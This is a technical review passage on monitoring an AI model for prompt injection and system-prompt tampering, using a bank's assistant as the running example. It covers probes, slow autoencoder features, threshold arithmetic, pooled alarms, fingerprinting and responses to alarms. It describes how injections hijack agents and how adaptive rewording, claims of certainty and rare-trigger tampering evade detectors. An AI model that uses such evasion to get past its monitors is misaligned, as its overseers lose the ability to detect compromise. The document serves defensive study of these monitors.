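A model's internal activity can clearly show an injection even when the model follows it. Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect injections from the internal activity of eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. In tests where the agent's instructions, its tasks and the type of attack were all new, the AUROC was 0.934 to 0.979. They then had a language model keep rewriting injections until the injections succeeded against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The probes still scored 0.999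 and 0.992 on these attacks.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* examines 634 turns in which a Qwen3-8B agent had received an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the risk but the model took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not discuss the risk. Probes trained to predict whether an attack on this model would succeed scored 0.825 to 0.891, while those trained only to detect an attack's presence scored 0.959 to 0.976.

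Given this gap, a presence detector can be used to warn the model instead of blocking. When the probe fired, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning against injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. After a false alarm, the customer with the lost card would still get an answer, and the model would only do a little extra reasoning.

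### Signals from the response

A model processes the whole input, then writes the response one token at a time. Four of the five methods in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* use only activations from when the model processes the input, so a program can block the response before it begins. The fifth, the J-lens classifier, also uses activations from the first 20 tokens of the response, so it has to wait until the model has written them. If the bank's website displays text as the model writes it, the customer may already have read those tokens.

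A late signal can still be useful if the bank waits for it before risky actions and, for ordinary answers, uses it only for monitoring.

The few results available do not show that the later reading is better evidence of compromise, even though obedience happens in the response. The J-lens classifier had the lowest score of the five on Gemma's successful attacks, probably because it tests for signs of recognition rather than obedience. Dong and colleagues found their signal strongest around the point where the response begins, and weaker once the agent had written its tool call. Their probe also doesn't measure obedience, only whether an attack is present. A probe trained to detect obedience from the response might do much better.

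### Sparse autoencoders and slow features

The directions in PVDetector came from questions that the researchers had sorted by hand. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without such labels. At the layer of the small model Gemma-2-2B used in the study below, the activations of a token are a list of 2,304 numbers, few of which mean anything alone. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, here 16,384, and rebuilds each list from about 20 of them:

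$$\hat x = W f + b.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt list, $f$ gives each feature's activity level (nearly all are zero), each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. Many of the resulting features are easy to interpret. In one model, for example, a feature responds to the abbreviation that introduces a US patent number.

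An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats every token separately. That is a drawback for monitoring, because an agent may read an injected instruction and act on it hundreds of tokens later. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, published in July 2026, give each feature $j$ a memory:

$$m_j(t) = (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j(t) + \lambda_j\,m_j(t-1).$$

At token $t$, the feature's state $m_j$ combines its new activity $a_j$ with its previous state. Training sets $\lambda_j$, a number between 0 and 0.999, separately for each feature. Features with a low $\lambda_j$ change quickly and mostly track individual words, while those with a high $\lambda_j$ change slowly and tend to track the subject of a passage.

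In their case study, Luo and colleagues used records of an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B as it did banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo, some with an injection and some without. They ran each record through Gemma-2-2B, which served as an outside monitor. They trained a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later without retraining.

Fast features and ordinary autoencoders gave the strongest signal at the injection itself. Further on, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features (the 1% with the highest $\lambda_j$) still gave a clearer signal.

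The memory alone can't explain this in every slow feature. One slow feature that the paper lists for Gemma has a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918, so without new activity its state would halve about every eight tokens and be negligible long before the 350th. Such a feature must keep reactivating as the text continues. Luo and colleagues also suspect that both memory and reactivation contribute.

To test whether the monitor uses this information, researchers asked it whether to flag the record and shifted its activations slightly along a direction built from the slow features. This changed its preference for "yes" more than shifts along directions built from fast features or ordinary autoencoders did. The shift affected only Gemma's verdict, so the result doesn't show what drove the original agent.

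The case study included only failed injections. The researchers excluded successful ones because a monitor could otherwise detect the agent's malicious action, such as a money transfer, without having detected the injection. This makes the result a cleaner test of memory, but it leaves out every case of compromise. PIShield scored failed and successful attacks differently, so slow features may not do as well on successful ones. The monitor may also have detected remarks in which the agent declined the injected request. More generally, a probe can learn incidental properties of its training conversations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) addresses this problem by training on closely matched harmless examples.

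Even so, this monitor also covers text the agent wrote after the injection, so the study comes closer than TaskTracker, PVDetector or AlignSentinel to comparing prompt and response. A researcher could make that comparison by recording the slow features at the end of the customer's question and again during the answer, then measuring the distance between them. If the question is about a lost card and the answer is about an investment site, features that track the subject should differ. The test would need ordinary conversations as a baseline, and both successful and failed attacks.

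## Thresholds, false alarms and evidence pooled over many conversations

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches most attacks and flags only a very small share of harmless conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges in a month, each a user prompt and its response, and that attackers compromise 100 of them. The detector flags 90% of the compromised exchanges.

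| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 47% |

At the higher rate, staff would read about 112 alarms for each real one. At two minutes per alarm, reading them all would take 336 hours a month.

If attackers compromise a share $\pi$ of all exchanges, and the detector has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

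$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

At least half the alarms are real only if the false-positive rate $f$ is at most about $\pi t$, which is 0.009% here. In the earlier hand-sorted example, two alarms in three were real despite a higher false-positive rate, because attackers had compromised one conversation in twenty, compared with one in 10,000 here.

A false-positive rate this low is hard even to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the bank would need to run the detector on about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. OpenAI tested its guardrail on 500. Even with no false alarms in 500 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

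A second check on the flagged exchanges helps if it makes different mistakes. If it also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, 81 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. But if both checks measure text similarity, they will probably both flag the assistant's proper refusals, and the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

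### Detectors on unfamiliar data

The calculation assumes that the bank knows both error rates, but these can change a lot when the data change. Three 2026 studies measured how much, though not for the prompt-response gap. An operator who sets a threshold on one set of conversations and applies it to another still faces the same problem.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of four open models to recognise malicious prompts. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Researchers usually split such a collection at random, so the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing and trained on the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across the four models, it fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

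This may be partly because six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well on them by recognising the dataset rather than the attack. A classifier trained on the same kind of activations identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed attacks with harmless prompts, so that isn't the whole explanation. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap between the two kinds of test.

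The results on harmless data are the most worrying for an operator choosing a threshold, because at the same threshold the probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of the e-mails in another. Fomin also notes that TaskTracker's tests held out types of attack but not whole datasets, so its near-perfect scores may not carry over to new sources.

A gap detector needs no attacks to set its baseline, so it can't learn to recognise a dataset of attacks in this way. Its test could still be misleading if the bank takes harmless conversations from its own logs and attacks from a public benchmark. The two will differ in length and style, and the detector may score well by measuring that difference. The bank could apply Fomin's approach to its own records by leaving a whole month or product out of the baseline, then counting how many of the omitted conversations the detector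 flags.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared many detectors that read only the prompt. They trained the detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections and tested them on held-out prompts from the same collections and on three new sets. The table covers three of the detectors: one based on word frequencies, a simple classifier applied to embeddings, and the neural network DeBERTa. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

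| Test set | Word frequencies | Embeddings | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.896; 27.6% | 0.933; 50.8% | 0.986; 74.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.673; 11.1% | 0.828; 18.7% | 0.854; 33.7% |
| Injections and harmless prompts worded like attacks | 0.923; 23.2% | 0.647; 1.4% | 0.878; 35.2% |
| A larger injection benchmark | 0.743; 3.8% | 0.803; 6.3% | 0.815; 9.8% |

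On the last set, DeBERTa missed nine attacks in ten at a 1% false-positive rate, even though its AUROC was 0.815. On the third set, word frequencies had a higher AUROC than DeBERTa but caught fewer attacks at the same false-positive rate.

These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda chose the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate from each test set's own results, whereas an operator has to fix it before seeing the new data. The third set has only 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows only about three false alarms, and the results there were unstable. At a 5% false-positive rate, DeBERTa caught an average of 60% of the attacks, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three versions trained on different samples of the same data.

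The embedding detector did worst where harmless prompts were worded like attacks. For a gap detector, the difficult harmless cases are mainly refusals, one-word messages and creative tasks. The bank's test should include these in realistic proportions, since a test with only ordinary questions and answers would greatly underestimate the false-positive rate.

### A good ranking with a poor threshold

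In November 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested an alarm that uses only the model's output. A program asks a model to sort news articles into four topics, and an attacker plants a note in an article to make the model choose a false topic. The model returns a probability for each topic. If the highest probability is $p_{\max}$, the alarm goes off when

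$$1 - p_{\max} > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set on clean articles so that about 5% of them cause an alarm. The program then sends the article to a person.

The hijacked answers were usually less confident than normal ones (AUROC 0.92 to 0.93). But on three language models, the alarm missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks caused by a plain note. When the note also claimed certainty, it missed 95% to 100%. Attackers who know how a detector works can adapt to it, as Shi and colleagues also found with Gemini.

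The threshold failed because the least confident clean answers kept it low. Most clean answers were nearly certain, but the alarm could flag at most 5% of them, so it went off only for answers as doubtful as that 5%. In one example, the highest probability had to fall below about 0.62 to 0.72, depending on the model, so the alarm missed a hijacked answer with a probability of 0.73.

The bank's refusals would have the same effect on a gap detector. In the earlier invented figures, a tenth of the responses are refusals, with a mean similarity of 0.40. If the similarities follow a bell curve and the bank allows a 1% false-positive rate over all its responses, the threshold must be about 0.30, which flags a tenth of the refusals and almost nothing else. The hijacked answer has a similarity of 0.31, so the detector would miss it unless refusals had their own baseline.

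A threshold is also unreliable if it is set on too few clean examples. Yao and colleagues set one model's threshold repeatedly, each time using 100 clean articles drawn at random from 500. On the same test articles, the share of missed hijacks usually ranged from 24% to 64%. A 5% threshold set on 100 articles depends on the five or six least confident ones, and a 1% threshold would depend on one or two. The bank therefore needs thousands of conversations for its baseline, even if a few hundred are enough to estimate the mean.

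Preventing hijacks worked better than the alarm in these tests. Rules in the system message to treat the article only as data reduced the more confident hijacks from nearly 100% to between 1% and 3%. On one model, 33% remained when the same rules came after the question.

### Pooling many exchanges

An alarm about one exchange has to rely on very little evidence. Tampering with the system prompt affects exchanges for as long as the change remains, so the bank can combine evidence from many of them. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the standardised gaps of $n$ exchanges, with larger gaps counted as positive. The pooled score is

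$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the exchanges are ordinary and independent, $Z$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If tampering raises every gap by $\delta$ standard deviations, the mean of $Z$ becomes $\delta\sqrt{n}$. A shift of half a standard deviation cannot be reliably detected in a single exchange, since about 31% of ordinary exchanges are at least that far above the mean. Over 100 exchanges, the same shift gives an expected $Z$ of $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

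Pooling also reduces the number of decisions. The bank could divide its million exchanges into 10,000 batches of 100 and raise an alarm when $Z$ exceeds 4. If $Z$ follows a bell curve, chance would cause about one false alarm every three months. Tampering that shifts scores by half a standard deviation would trigger the alarm in about 84% of the affected batches. The bell curve is a safer assumption here than for single exchanges, because averages of many scores tend towards it.

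Pooling could reveal attacks that stay close to the user's topic. In the earlier calculation, investment advice inserted into an answer about savings shifted the similarity by only about 0.3 standard deviations. If an altered system prompt inserted the advice into every such answer, pooling about 280 of them would give an expected $Z$ of 5. Pooling does not help if the shift is zero, and the shift may be close to zero when an attacker makes the assistant give wrong figures in otherwise normal answers.

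The assumption of independence matters a great deal. When the bank's app stops working, thousands of customers ask about it on the same day, and many of their conversations may have unusual gaps for the same reason. If any two exchanges have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of $Z$ is no longer 1 but

$$\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.05$ and 100 exchanges, the score's standard deviation is 2.4, so the expected score of 5 is only about two standard deviations above normal. Adding more exchanges hardly helps, because the expected score can never be more than $\delta/\sqrt{\rho}$, or about 2.2, standard deviations above normal. The bank should therefore measure how much its batch averages varied in the past instead of relying on the formula for independent exchanges.

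Pooling works poorly when few exchanges are affected. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them shifts by $\delta$, the expected $Z$ is $\varepsilon\delta\sqrt{n}$.

| Attack | Share of exchanges affected | Shift in each, in standard deviations | Result of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering that affects every answer | All | 0.5 | $Z$ of 5 after 100 exchanges |
| One-off injection | 1 in a batch of 100 | 5 | $Z$ of 0.5, which looks normal |
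| Tampering triggered by rare questions | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | $Z$ of 5 after 1,000,000 exchanges |

A one-off injection with a large gap is easier to detect by checking each exchange separately, because pooling averages it with many normal exchanges. Counting alarms does not help much either. In the opening example, chance alone would make the monthly number of false alarms vary by about 100, which is more than the 90 real alarms.

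The bank can pool exchanges by topic to detect conditional tampering. Suppose the altered instruction applies to only one question in 1,000 and shifts those answers by half a standard deviation. If the bank pooled all traffic, it would need 100 million exchanges to reach an expected score of 5. If it pooled only the affected questions, it would need 100 of them, which the assistant would receive in about 100,000 exchanges. However, the bank doesn't know which questions to group, and each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm. An attacker's trigger may also be a particular phrase that appears in questions across several of the bank's topics.

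When a change to the system prompt lasts, the bank can also run slow checks on just a sample of responses. *DiFR* (2025) argues that customers can gain confidence that a provider is running a model correctly by checking a random sample of outputs, because systematic faults appear consistently in such samples. The paper's method detected a model running at reduced numerical precision almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. The paper does not test system prompts, but the same reasoning applies to a judge that takes several seconds per response. If tampering makes the assistant break a rule in 2% of its answers, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

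### Comparing the live assistant with a trusted copy

The bank can rule out many shared causes of unusual gaps by running a second copy of the assistant with the trusted system prompt and with actions disabled. It would send both copies the same sample of user prompts and compare their responses. An app failure would change both sets of responses in much the same way, while an altered system prompt would change only the live assistant's. The comparison is most useful when the bank can't inspect the live system prompt directly, for instance because another company runs the assistant.

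*Prompt Detective*, the tool in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, is the closest published method. It uses a statistical test to compare two groups of responses produced under different system prompts, to determine whether somebody else's assistant uses a particular system prompt. *PROMPRINT*, which has a similar aim, searches for questions to which a given system prompt produces a distinctive first token. These questions identified the system prompts effectively on four models. Both methods are meant to catch people who copy system prompts, whereas the bank wants to know whether its own has changed. Neither method measures the distance between a user prompt and its response.

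Other methods use questions unrelated to the assistant's work. A language model asked repeatedly for a random number strongly favours certain answers, a pattern called an output-distribution fingerprint. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) showed in *FLIPS* that system prompts affect such patterns. They asked 25 open models for random sequences of two symbols, varying the system prompt, sampling temperature and numerical precision to give 237 configurations in total. After 32 queries, a classifier identified the right configuration 77% of the time.

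When the system prompt was known to increase harmful answers, the classifier identified the configuration 86.2% of the time on average. That fell to 57.3% for prompts that gave the model a conservative persona and 55.0% for those that gave it a liberal one. An edit that only promotes an investment site might be harder to detect in random sequences than in answers about savings, so the bank should also ask questions from its own field.

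An attacker's edited system prompt would normally be new to the detector, and new configurations were much harder to detect. When a tenth of the configurations were missing from the training data, Richardeau and colleagues flagged 41% of the samples from those configurations, and only 23% of the flags were correct. In 90.9% of these samples, the classifier's best guess differed from the true configuration in just one respect, such as the system prompt. The bank's task is easier in one way, because it only has to decide whether the assistant still matches one known configuration, not which of 237 it matches. The study does not report error rates for this narrower task.

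*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tests the claimed identity of models rather than system prompts. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten simple tasks in four languages, such as naming a random colour or tossing a coin, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answer distributions.

| Comparison | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same model's answers | 0.14 |
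| The same model from two providers | 0.23 |
| Two different models | 0.46 |

With all 40 combinations of task and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that the test can be set to reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of wrong ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. An audit with 240 queries costs from a few hundredths of a cent to a few cents.

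Bruckner used the same system prompt throughout, so these results don't show how much a hidden change to it would alter the fingerprint. In ten of the 34 comparisons between providers of the same model, the divergence reached the range seen between different models. If the company running the assistant changed its provider, the bank could therefore get an alarm even though nobody had changed the system prompt. A daily check with a 7.3% false-positive rate would produce about 27 false alarms a year, which is acceptable if each one only prompts a closer look.

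Conditional tampering can escape all these comparisons if no test question triggers it, so reusing a random sample of real customers' questions is better than using a fixed list.

### What to do after an alarm

Blocking the response protects the customer immediately, but every false alarm then blocks a legitimate response. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how the cost of a false alarm compares with that of a missed attack. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review. With these costs, blocking at a 1% false-positive rate in the bank's invented traffic would prevent 90 attacks, worth 9,000, but would cost 9,999 in false alarms. At a 0.01% rate, it would prevent the same attacks and cost 100 in false alarms.

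The first result is probably too pessimistic for a gap detector. Many of the detector's false alarms will be on refusals, and a customer who was about to get a refusal loses very little if the bank replaces it with a standard one. Blocking an action, such as a payment, until the customer confirms it is also less disruptive than refusing it outright.

Sending the 10,089 alarms to reviewers would cost about 5,045 on the same scale. This is worthwhile if the reviewers recognise more than about 56% of the real attacks, but they may recognise fewer. In Anthropic's test of human approval, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, though they were approving an agent's actions rather than investigating alarms. Reviewers may also get used to dismissing alarms if only one in 112 is a real attack.

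Lan and colleagues tested a language model, GPT-5.5, as the reviewer. Three faster detectors handled the clear cases and sent it the uncertain ones. The test had 47,611 inputs, 88.2% of them attacks. To miss no more than 1% of the attacks, each combination of detector and reviewer had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to the reviewer, and it still flagged 40.6% to 45.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers had set the reviewer to avoid missing attacks, and it flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in the data they used to set it. The bank's traffic would contain far fewer attacks, so these percentages would not carry over, but the result still depends more on the reviewer when a detector passes on more cases.

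Regenerating the response is useful if something changes between attempts. For example, if the assistant read a web page containing an injected instruction, it can answer again without the page. If the bank retries without changing anything, the attack gets another chance to get past the detector. Suppose every attempt produces a hijacked response and the detector independently misses each one with a probability of 10%. With three retries, the chance that one of the four responses gets through is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. The bank should limit retries and, if they fail, refuse or hand the conversation to a person.

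Restoring a trusted system prompt is the right remedy for tampering but does nothing about an override. When a pooled alarm goes off, staff should therefore first check whether the live system prompt exactly matches the trusted copy. This check takes so little effort that even frequent false alarms would be tolerable. If the two differ, staff should save the altered version and the access logs before replacing it, to find out who changed it and which conversations it affected. They also need to close the route the attacker used, or the change may return. If the two match, the cause could still be a new model version, a forged system message or a change in what customers are asking.
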